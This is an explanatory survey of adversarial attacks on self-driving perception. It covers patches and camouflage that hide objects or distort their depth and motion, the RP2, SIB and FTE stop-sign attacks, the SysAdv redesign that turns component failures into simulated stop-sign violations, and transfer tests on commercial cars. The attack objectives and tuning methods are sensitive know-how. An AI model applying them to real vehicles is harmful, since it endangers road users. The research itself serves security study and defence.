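# Adversarial attacks that make driving systems miss objects or misjudge their distance or motion

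## How a car perceives the road, and why these attacks differ from misclassification

Adversarial attacks on driving systems are deliberate changes to a road scene or a car's sensor data that make the car's software represent its surroundings incorrectly. An attacker may stick a printed pattern on a sign, paint a vehicle or send false signals to a sensor. These changes exploit how a neural network computes its output, so they can cause errors even when they look like graffiti or a decorative print to a person.

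The best-known attacks make a system misclassify an object, such as by identifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Driving depends at least as much on judging whether an object is there, how far away it is and how it is moving. An attack on one of these judgements can leave the object's classification correct, or prevent the system from detecting the object at all. These attacks also need different methods, because other parts of the software make these judgements, some of them from a series of images rather than a single one.

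### From the sensors to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides an automated car's software into perception, planning and control. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that organizes a body of research. Suppose a van is travelling 30 m ahead of an automated car.

A car first records the road with its sensors. A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels but doesn't measure distance. LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, each with three coordinates in metres. Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance, direction and speed towards or away from the car, at a coarser resolution than the other two.

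An *object detector* then turns the image into a list of boxes. Each box has a class ("van") and a confidence score between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the network's output supports an object of that class being there. A *3D detector* also gives the van's position, size and heading in metres. If the car relies on cameras, a separate model may estimate *depth*, the distance from the sensor to each point in the scene. With one camera, the network can only infer depth from what it learned in training, such as how large vans usually appear at 30 m. With two cameras, the software can calculate depth from how far each point shifts between the left and right images.

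All of that concerns a single moment. A *tracker* matches the van in each new image to the van in the previous ones and keeps one record for it. It also estimates the van's velocity, often with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the position predicted from earlier ones. Trajectory prediction uses this record to estimate where the van will go over the next few seconds. The planner uses the van's position, speed and probable path to choose a path and speed for the car, and the controller converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

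Khan and colleagues point out that each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so an early error can carry through to braking. Many cars combine sensors to guard against this. One method merges the raw data before detection. Another runs a separate detector for each sensor and pairs the resulting boxes when they overlap enough. This gives the car a second source of information about each object, but an attacker can target the matching rule. Only a few of the 48 studies tested attacks on the combining step; most tested attacks on a single sensor.

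Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey of the same type, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and traced how errors move through the software. They stress that an attack can reliably corrupt one component without harming the vehicle. To cause harm, the error has to survive being combined with data from other sensors, last for enough frames and concern something close enough to matter.

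### Adversarial examples, and what the attacker knows

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term *adversarial example* for an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network answer wrongly. They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that made a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

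with every pixel still inside its valid range. On AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, changes too small to see turned a set of correctly recognised pictures into ostriches.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this vulnerability to the networks' largely linear arithmetic. An image has many thousands of pixels, and if each one changes slightly in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, the effects add up. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, illustrate this with a simple linear classifier in which a shift of 0.5 in every input value raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%. They add that researchers have not agreed on a full explanation.

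Those first experiments edited pixels directly, but an attacker on the street has to change an object. An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern optimised to change a model's output when it appears in the scene. *Adversarial camouflage* spreads an optimised texture over much of an object's surface so that it works from many angles. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* that physical patterns have to be strong enough for a camera to record, so people can usually see them. Making a pattern less conspicuous tends to make it weaker or more fragile.

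Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's structure and parameters, and can calculate how changing each pixel would alter the output. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has neither, and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker lacks access to the target model, so they optimise a pattern on another model and hope it also works on the target. The term "grey-box" is used inconsistently. Wei and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the structure but not the parameters, while Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer attacks.

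Attacks built for one model often transfer to others, but unevenly. Among six small classifiers of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples built for one caused errors in another at rates from 2% to 87%. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested transfer between detectors, using patterns trained to hide people. They scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. In digital tests, a pattern trained on the detector YOLOv2 cut the score of a different design, Faster R-CNN, from 82.2 to 21.5. A pattern trained on that same Faster R-CNN model transferred less well to the newer YOLOv3, cutting its score from 81.6 to 40.2. A plain grey patch cut Faster R-CNN's score to 50, so part of each drop comes from covering the person rather than from the pattern.

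### Optimising over many views

A pattern that works in one photograph often fails in the next, because the camera has moved or the light has changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by a method they named *expectation over transformation*. The attacker first specifies a distribution $T$ of the changes that a real view may bring: distance, angle, lighting, camera noise. At each step of the optimisation the computer draws some of these at random, applies them to the current version of the object and adjusts it to do better on average:

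$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \, \log P\big(y' \mid t(x')\big).$$

Here $x'$ is the altered object, $t(x')$ is its appearance after the change $t$, and $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's target class $y'$. Another term keeps the altered object looking like the original.

To test the method, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised to register as a rifle and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier output "rifle" for 82 of the photographs and some kind of turtle for 2. For a baseball with "espresso" as its target, it output "espresso" for 59. Fooling the classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a larger visible change.

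Simulation covers only the conditions the attacker thinks to include. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) warn in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that purely synthetic changes can miss subtleties of the physical world, and they combined simulation with photographs of signs under varied real conditions. An attack on a moving car must work across a wide range of distances and angles. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Seeing isn't Believing* that an earlier attack on detectors worked only up to 12 m away and 15° off centre, whereas a car may have to recognise a traffic light about 20 m away. They aimed for attacks that work from 1 to 25 m away and up to 60° to either side.

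### How a detector settles on one box

A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, while a detector computes many and then discards most of them. YOLO v2, the target of several early experiments, divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and computes five candidate boxes for each cell, 1,805 in total. Many of these boxes cover the same object.

The detector thins out the candidate boxes in two steps. It first drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. *Non-maximum suppression* then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this on the remaining boxes, so that each object ends up with a single box. The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

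In this example, a van has five heavily overlapping candidate boxes, and the threshold is 0.5. The scores are invented, but the procedure is standard.

| Candidate box | No attack | Attack on the strongest box only | Attack on all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Detector's output | One van (box A) | One van (box B) | Nothing |

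Without an attack, the threshold removes E, and A displaces B, C and D. If the attacker forces A down to 0.05, the detector keeps B instead, and the rest of the car's software still receives a detection of a van in almost the same position, with a score of 0.85. If the attacker suppresses B as well, the detector keeps C. The van disappears when A, B, C and D all fall below 0.5 and E stays below it. Wu and colleagues identify this as the reason detectors are hard to fool. Hundreds or thousands of candidates may overlap one object, and a single pattern has to suppress them all.

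Altering an image can also make the network propose new boxes. In an early digital attack, *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), Xie, Wang and colleagues found that the network could classify these new boxes correctly. They therefore attacked around 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300, so that most boxes the network was likely to propose lay within a few pixels of one they had already attacked. Average precision across all classes fell from between 59 and 72, depending on the network, to between 2 and 6. Scattering the same pixel changes at random over the image barely affected the scores, which shows that the drop depended on how the changes were arranged and not on their size alone.

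### Four goals and their objectives

An attacker turns a goal into a number that a computer can minimise. In the physical attacks, that number is usually an average over many simulated views, written with $\mathbb{E}$ below.

To change the class, the attacker picks a wrong class $y'$ and raises its probability in every candidate box. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN in this way. Leaving aside a term that limits how much the sign changes, they minimised

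$$\mathbb{E} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(p_i, y'),$$

where $p_i$ holds the class probabilities for box $i$ out of $m$, and $L$ measures how far they are from the wanted class. Nothing in this expression concerns the position of the box. If the attack works as intended, the car still receives an object in roughly the right place, under the wrong name.

A *hiding attack* makes the detector report nothing where a real object stands. Eykholt and colleagues minimised the highest score that any box gives to the object,

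$$\mathbb{E} \; \max_i \, s_i,$$

until it fell below the detection threshold. Once the strongest box has dropped, the next one becomes the maximum, so the optimisation works its way down the list. Wu and colleagues press on all the boxes at once, by minimising the sum of $\max(s_i+1,\,0)^2$. Their scores are raw outputs, positive for an object and negative for none, and a box that already scores below −1 adds nothing to the sum. The pattern therefore wastes none of its capacity on boxes that the detector would discard anyway.

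*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) shows how different these two goals are in practice. The YOLOv2 detector computes an objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains anything, separately from its class scores. The researchers trained one patch to lower objectness and another to lower the score for "person", then pasted each onto photographs of pedestrians. With the objectness patch, the detector found 26% of the people it had found without any patch. With the class patch it found 78%, not much below the 87% for a patch of random noise. Lowering the class score tended to switch the person to some other class, so the detector still reported an object. One patch trained on both scores together came out resembling a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

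Depth is a quantity, so there is no threshold to cross: any shift is an error, and a larger shift is a larger error. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, select one object with a mask $M$, which is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and choose a false distance $C$. They then minimise

$$L\big(f(x'),\; C \cdot M + y \cdot (1-M)\big),$$

where $f(x')$ is the depth map that the model computes from the altered image and $y$ is the true one. This pulls the object towards $C$ and holds the rest of the scene in place. With $C$ at 100 m, the method could make a car 20 m away register at 80 m. The changes were faint edits to digital images, a much easier setting than paint on a real car.

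Falsifying motion requires errors that agree with each other over time. If $b_k$ is an object's true position in frame $k$, and $\hat b_k$ is the position that the detector reports, a simple objective is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \hat b_k - (b_k + k\,d) \big\|,$$

where $d$ is the false movement per frame. Random errors of the same size would largely cancel out in the tracker, whereas these all point the same way. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes two related approaches. One disturbs only a few frames and leaves the tracker in error long afterwards. The other searches for the spot on an object where a patch will best shift the position and shape of its box.

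### Which errors change the driving

If an attack makes the detector call the van 30 m ahead a truck, the box, distance and speed stay the same. A planner that keeps a safe gap therefore keeps the same gap, and in ordinary following, mistaking one large vehicle for another may not change any decision. The class does matter when a traffic rule depends on it, as with a stop sign, or when the software predicts different movements for a pedestrian and a cyclist. An engineer might also program a car to leave more room behind trucks.

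If the van is missing from the list, the lane registers as empty and the planner may accelerate. If the van is listed at too great a distance, the car brakes late. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 m for a car at 60 km/h on a dry road. The depth error above, which turned 20 m into 80 m, would give the planner an apparent margin of 60 m when the real margin is zero. The car would reach a stationary obstacle in 1.2 seconds unless another sensor corrected the error.

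Motion errors can be much smaller and still matter, because the tracker divides a change of position by a very short time:

$$\text{speed error} = \frac{\text{change in position error}}{\text{time between frames}}.$$

Suppose frames arrive every 0.1 s and an attack shifts the van's box 0.2 m sideways from one frame to the next. The raw estimate of the van's sideways speed is then 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 m/s, although the van isn't moving sideways. Trajectory prediction multiplies this speed by time, so it places the van 4 m to the side after two seconds, about a lane's width. The planner may then brake or steer to avoid a van that is staying in its lane.

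The usual scoring method would still count a detection as correct if it placed a 2 m wide van 0.2 m too far to one side. The detected and true positions would share 1.8 m of a combined 2.2 m width, which gives an intersection over union of 0.82, and a common benchmark rule accepts anything from 0.5 upwards.

One such shift achieves little, though. If the box is still 0.2 m off in the next frame, the apparent speed falls back to zero, and a Kalman filter damps a single jump anyway. To sustain a false speed of 2 m/s for half a second, the attack has to shift the box another 0.2 m in every frame until it is 1 m out of place.

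Zhang, Luo and colleagues reach a compatible view by studying LiDAR attacks that fabricate a vehicle. The false vehicle must appear very close to trigger hard braking directly, and creating one within 5 m is still difficult against modern sensors. They consider a moving false vehicle at medium range more feasible, if it persists over many frames. The prediction system can then forecast that it will cross the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the expected collision.

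### What the experiments measure

Most papers on hiding attacks report a *misdetection rate*, the share of frames in which the detector outputs nothing where the object stands. This rate depends on the confidence threshold. Chen and colleagues counted a sign as undetected only when its score was under 30%, although the software's default was 50%, which made it harder for the attack to succeed. Because of this dependence, Wu and colleagues report success rates alongside average precision, which covers all thresholds but is harder to interpret.

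Papers on depth attacks report the error in metres, either averaged over the object or as a root mean square over the whole image. The root mean square gives more weight to large errors. As a rough guide to scale, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) cites mean errors above 6 m from printed patches on a vehicle and above 10 m from textures that cover the whole vehicle. Papers on position attacks report either *box displacement*, which is the distance in pixels or metres between an object's predicted and true bounding boxes, or the loss of overlap between those boxes.

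All of these are component-level measures of whether one model gave a wrong output. Braking and collision rates are system-level measures of how often the whole car did something wrong. Converting one into the other is hard. A misdetection rate of 85% does not mean that the car collides in 85% of approaches, because the missed frames may occur while the object is still far away, or the tracker may fill the gaps. The tracker can also help the attacker. Zhang, Luo and colleagues classify an attack as intermittent if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, but tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

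### From altered images to objects that detectors missed

In an early test beyond digital images, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them. A significant portion still misled a classifier, though Eykholt and colleagues point out that the test did not vary the angle or distance. In 2017, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues used posters and stickers on stop signs to make a road-sign classifier fail, including on video from a passing car.

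In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on those same images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues thought that testing a classifier was a poor substitute for testing a detector. Evtimov's group had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels, which probably removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find its own box and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern reaches the internal classifier at a different offset each time. Lu and colleagues wrote that, as of October 2017, there was no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector, though they did not rule out the possibility.

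In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry) presented images that deceived both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, as well as adversarial physical objects, but its method needed large changes to the image. In 2018, Chen and colleagues made stop signs that Faster R-CNN labelled as other objects, and Eykholt and colleagues made stop signs that YOLO v2 failed to detect in most video frames. In 2019, Thys and colleagues made a patch that hid people. People are harder to hide than stop signs because they vary much more, in shape, pose and clothing. In the list that Wei and colleagues compiled, the earliest camouflage against vehicle detectors dates from 2018, the earliest patches against optical flow (the estimated movement of each pixel between two images) from 2019, and the earliest physical patches against depth estimation from 2022.

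The stop-sign experiments of 2018 did not use an automated car. Chen and colleagues filmed their drive-by tests with a phone on the windscreen, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their signs would work on a real autonomous vehicle.

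## Stop-sign patches in a simulated driving system and on commercial cars

The stop sign is the most studied target for hiding attacks on cars, and studies of it provide the best evidence on whether a fooled detector leads to a wrong action. Most of that evidence comes from one research group at the University of California, Irvine. The group fed the errors of attacked detectors into a simulated driving system in one study, and drove four commercial car models past attacked signs in another. Both studies used the same three published attacks, abbreviated RP2, SIB and FTE.

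### How the three attacks hide a sign

RP2 stands for "robust physical perturbations". Eykholt and colleagues adapted it from an earlier attack on classifiers. The optimisation changes only the pixels in a region of the sign that the attacker chooses. The poster version uses the whole face of the sign, and the sticker version uses two horizontal bars near the top and bottom. The optimisation minimises the detector's highest score for "stop sign" along with two penalties. One rises when the pattern contains colours that a printer can't reproduce. The other is *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pattern smooth. Without this penalty, the patterns were pixelated and lost their effect as the camera moved away.

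The first patterns also failed whenever the sign moved to a different part of the image, because a pattern has to work in whichever cells of YOLO v2's grid the sign occupies. To address this, Eykholt and colleagues placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation.

SIB, named after the title *Seeing isn't Believing*, also interferes with earlier stages of the network. A detector turns an image into features, such as edges and shapes, over many internal or "hidden" layers, and only the last layer outputs boxes and scores. Zhao and colleagues minimise

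$$\alpha\, C + \beta\, p + \frac{c}{\sum |v - v'|^2},$$

where $C$ is the confidence of the sign's box, $p$ is the probability of the class "stop sign", and $v$ and $v'$ are the hidden-layer features of the clean sign and the altered one. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ set the weight of each term. The fraction shrinks as the two sets of features move apart, so the optimisation favours patterns that disturb the sign's features well before the last layer.

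In a test on YOLOv3, this extra term raised the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign from 53% to 60%. Realistic backgrounds brought a larger gain, from 31% to 53%. Detectors are trained on photographs in which stop signs stand on poles beside roads, and their output depends partly on that context. Outdoors, SIB hid a sign from YOLOv3 in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole, but in only 53% when it had one. Zhao and colleagues therefore optimised their patterns on street pictures, with the sign in a plausible position.

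Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced FTE. They aimed it at YOLOv5 and at a 40 km/h speed-limit sign, not a stop sign. To imitate a shaking camera and a distant sign, they added blur and lower resolution to the simulated views. YOLOv5 computes 25,200 candidate boxes for an image of 640 × 640 pixels, and most of them cover other things or just a corner of the sign. FTE selects the boxes that overlap the sign well, takes the ten most confident, and minimises the average of

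$$\frac{1}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is a box's probability of containing an object. This expression equals 10 for a box at 0.9, 2 for a box at 0.5 and about 1.1 for a box at 0.1. The most confident boxes therefore dominate the average. A second term limits how much the sign changes.

These are the success rates from the original papers, as shares of video frames in which the detector missed the sign:

| Attack | Attacked detector | Test | Success | Transfer to other detectors |
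|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (stickers) | YOLO v2 | Outdoors, from 9 m | 63.5% | 18.9% on Faster R-CNN |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | From a car at 30 km/h, within 25 m | 72% on a straight road, 60% at a crossroads | Mostly under 20% outdoors |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | From a car at 20 to 30 km/h, within 30 m | 96.5% | 71% to 98% on four detectors |

The table doesn't rank the attacks, because the signs, distances and detectors all differ. SIB, for example, transferred much better when Zhao and colleagues built it on Faster R-CNN, with 58% to 78% success outdoors. They also found that the attack weakened as the camera approached, hiding the sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m but 70% at 10 to 15 m, because the detector has more pixels up close.

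Two early tests used commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one car's sign recognition. Jia and colleagues drove a 2021 car past their altered sign, and the car's screen did not show the 40 km/h limit.

### A simulated car approaches the sign

None of these experiments showed whether a car would run a stop sign. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported an early finding that neither RP2 nor FTE had any effect on a complete simulated driving system at ordinary speeds. The full study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), added SIB and covered four detectors.

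None of the three attacks came with public code. The researchers rebuilt RP2 and FTE from the papers and printed patterns that SIB's authors supplied. Their RP2 stickers hid the sign in 61.0% of frames under the original conditions, close to the published 63.5%.

Earlier teams had mostly moved the camera straight towards the sign. Wang and colleagues put the sign at the roadside, where a real one stands, and filmed along the lane from 45 m to 4 m away. They split this stretch into nine distance bands and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per rate. The simulator then deleted detections at the same rates. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in a band, the simulator deleted each detection in that band with a probability of 60%.

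The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's driving software Apollo, and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. Each attack got ten runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack | Detector | Component-level success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
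| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The researchers judged attacks only at speeds where the car reliably stopped for a clean sign. The 5.2% for SIB on Faster R-CNN is far below the original result. The researchers suspect their copy of Faster R-CNN differed from the one Zhao's team attacked, which would mean the pattern barely transferred between two versions of the same design.

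The 71.2% for RP2 is less impressive than it looks, because it averages all nine bands, including five in which YOLO v2 couldn't find a clean sign either:

| Distance | Clean sign detected | RP2 sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

By the same calculation, a clean stop sign would score 66.4%. The stickers added about five percentage points, all within 10 m of the sign. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

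### Why the car still stopped

A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and braking hard at 6 m/s² stops in about 15 m (13.4² / (2 × 6)). A hiding attack therefore has to keep the sign out of the car's tracker until the car is within 15 m of the sign.

Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six misses in a row, and SIB did not come close to causing that on YOLOv3. At 15 to 20 m, the detector found the clean sign in every frame and the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. A car at 30 mph crosses those five metres in 0.37 seconds, which gives it about seven images at 20 per second. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in six particular images is less than one in a million at this 9.6% miss rate.

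The outcome depends on how hard the car brakes:

| Speed | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 m/s², the original FTE pattern did cause violations at 35 mph, in 20% to 50% of runs depending on the tracker's settings. It caused none with braking of 6 m/s². The pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 m, and at the lower braking limit the car needs 36 m to stop, so it has to react within that range. The finding that these attacks had no effect therefore depends on the car braking hard.

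The simulation also drew each miss independently. Consecutive frames on a real road look similar, so misses probably come in runs, and a tracker drops an object only after a run of misses. The method may therefore somewhat underestimate how effective the original attacks are.

### SysAdv, a redesign around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues concluded that the attacks were optimized for the wrong distances. They proposed a redesign called SysAdv, which makes two changes that an attacker can apply to any of the existing methods.

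The first concerns how large the sign appears in the images used for optimisation. FTE sampled sizes uniformly, so a sign 300 pixels wide came up as often as one 30 pixels wide. An approaching car records a different mix. If a sign of width $L$ stands at distance $D$ from a camera with focal length $f$, its size in the image is

$$s = \frac{Lf}{D}.$$

A car at constant speed $v$ that starts $D_0$ away and records $\eta$ images per second has recorded this many by the time the sign reaches size $s$:

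$$F(s) = \left(D_0 - \frac{Lf}{s}\right)\frac{\eta}{v}.$$

The derivative gives the number of images at each size:

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\, s^2}.$$

The number of images a car records with a sign at a given width falls with the square of that width. The car records four times as many images with a sign about 30 pixels wide as with one about 60 pixels wide, and a hundred times as many as with one about 300 pixels wide. SysAdv samples sign sizes in these proportions.

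The second change is that SysAdv optimises only for a limited range of distances. Inside the minimum braking distance, a detection comes too late for the car to stop in time, and beyond a certain distance the detector misses even an unaltered sign. A narrower range also makes the optimisation easier. In a purely simulated test of RP2 on YOLO v2, a pattern optimised for signs of 30 to 100 pixels succeeded in 81.1% of frames at 15 to 20 m, compared with 1.0% for one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. The wide-range pattern did far better at 4 to 5 m, with 98.6% against 6.7%, but at that distance the car can no longer stop in time.

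The researchers printed new signs and filmed them on the road as before. This table gives the component-level success of each original attack, followed by its success with both changes:

| Distance | RP2 on YOLO v2 | FTE on YOLOv3 | FTE on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 10.0% → 65.8% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% → 88.0% | 0% → 34.7% | 0% → 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% → 100% | 12.7% → 94.0% | 0.3% → 47.2% |
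| 20–25 m | 99.9% → 100% | 57.1% → 99.4% | 11.8% → 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 100% → 100% | 99.4% → 100% | 51.6% → 99.7% |

In the simulator, the redesigned signs produced these violation rates over ten runs each:

| Attack and speed | Original | New sizes only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
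| FTE on YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average rises from zero to 72%, a gain of 72 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as an increase of "around 70%". The new sizes alone raise it by 20 points and the new range alone by 28, so the two changes together add more than the sum of their separate gains.

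Slower cars were harder to fool. At 25 mph, a car can wait until it is about 10 m from the line to decide whether to stop, and the redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 4.3% of frames at 10 to 15 m. The tracker never lost the sign. The single violation in ten runs came from a version of the pattern with a smoothness penalty like RP2's. At 35 mph, the car has to decide at about 20 m, where the sign is small and the attack works nearly all the time.

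The result for stop signs doesn't hold for every object. Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial print from an earlier paper. The original print already led to collisions in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and SysAdv raised this to 82%.

All of these attacks were white-box. The researchers did not test SysAdv on a physical car and left its effect there an open question.

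### Four commercial cars on a rooftop

The group's second study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), was written for the 2025 NDSS security conference. It tested transfer attacks on four commercial cars, whose manufacturers keep their sign-recognition models secret. The paper lists five cars, all from model year 2023 or 2024: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One of the five is an untested decoy. By agreement with the manufacturers, the paper calls the tested cars C1 to C4 and doesn't reveal which is which.

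C1 displays only stop signs, C3 and C4 display only speed limits, and C2 displays both. That makes five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tried RP2, SIB and FTE on each pair, optimising each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, for 30 combinations. They put the signs on the roof of a parking structure and, for each combination, drove past three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away. An attack succeeded if the car's screen failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Without an attack, every car displayed every sign it supports.

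Each cell below covers six runs, three for each substitute detector:

| Car and sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The transfer rates in the original papers average 51.6%. The two successful combinations, RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, both hid the stop sign from C2. Both attacks failed on the same car and sign when their substitute detectors were swapped.

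The published success rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2, which had the lowest rate (18.9%), fooled C2 in all three runs, while FTE, which had the highest (89.8%), failed everywhere. A plausible reason is that Jia and colleagues had trained all their detectors on the same collection of sign photographs, so the detectors probably had more in common with each other than with the software in a commercial car. Jia and colleagues also confirmed to Wang and colleagues that their own success on a 2021 car came from a single attempt.

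Nobody outside the manufacturer knows why C2 was so easy to fool. Wang and colleagues, who reported the weakness to the manufacturer, suggest that C2's designers may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that its software lags behind current research models. They ruled out a stored map as the reason some attacks failed, since no map shows temporary signs on a rooftop.

### Signs that stay in memory

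While investigating the low success rate, the researchers found a feature they call *spatial memorisation*. Once the software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. A tracker also retains objects when detection briefly fails, but typically for three seconds at most.

They found this by parking each car, holding up a sign ahead of it for one or three seconds, and then hiding the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. C3 and C4 then displayed the speed limit from the hidden sign. C2 did the same, and it also kept a stop sign on its screen until it had passed the spot. These three cars behaved this way in every trial, while C1 never did.

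This makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single brief detection anywhere on the approach is enough to store it. It makes an *appearing attack*, which causes a detector to report a sign that isn't there, easier because the attack needs to succeed only once.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. C1 has no such memory but still resisted all six attacks on it, while C2, the only car the attacks fooled, does have it. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation only as one factor that may be important.

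### Scoring a whole approach

Wang and colleagues then worked out how memorisation changes the meaning of a success rate. Suppose a detector first finds a clean sign at distance $d$, the car moves at speed $v$, and the software has to detect a sign for a time $t$ before storing it. The approach then contains $d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign. Researchers usually measure the success rate of an attack in $n$ distance bands, as $f_1$ to $f_n$. A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, so its system-level score is a product:

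$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance:

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

If an attack always fails in the first of two bands of an approach and always succeeds in the second, its average success rate is 50%, whether it is a hiding or an appearing attack. With memorisation, the hiding attack succeeds 0% of the time and the appearing attack 100%.

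The same effect holds with less extreme numbers. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each of ten stretches of road, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To reach 90% overall, it would need about a 99% chance in each stretch. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one stretch, so a 10% chance per stretch would give it a 65% chance overall.

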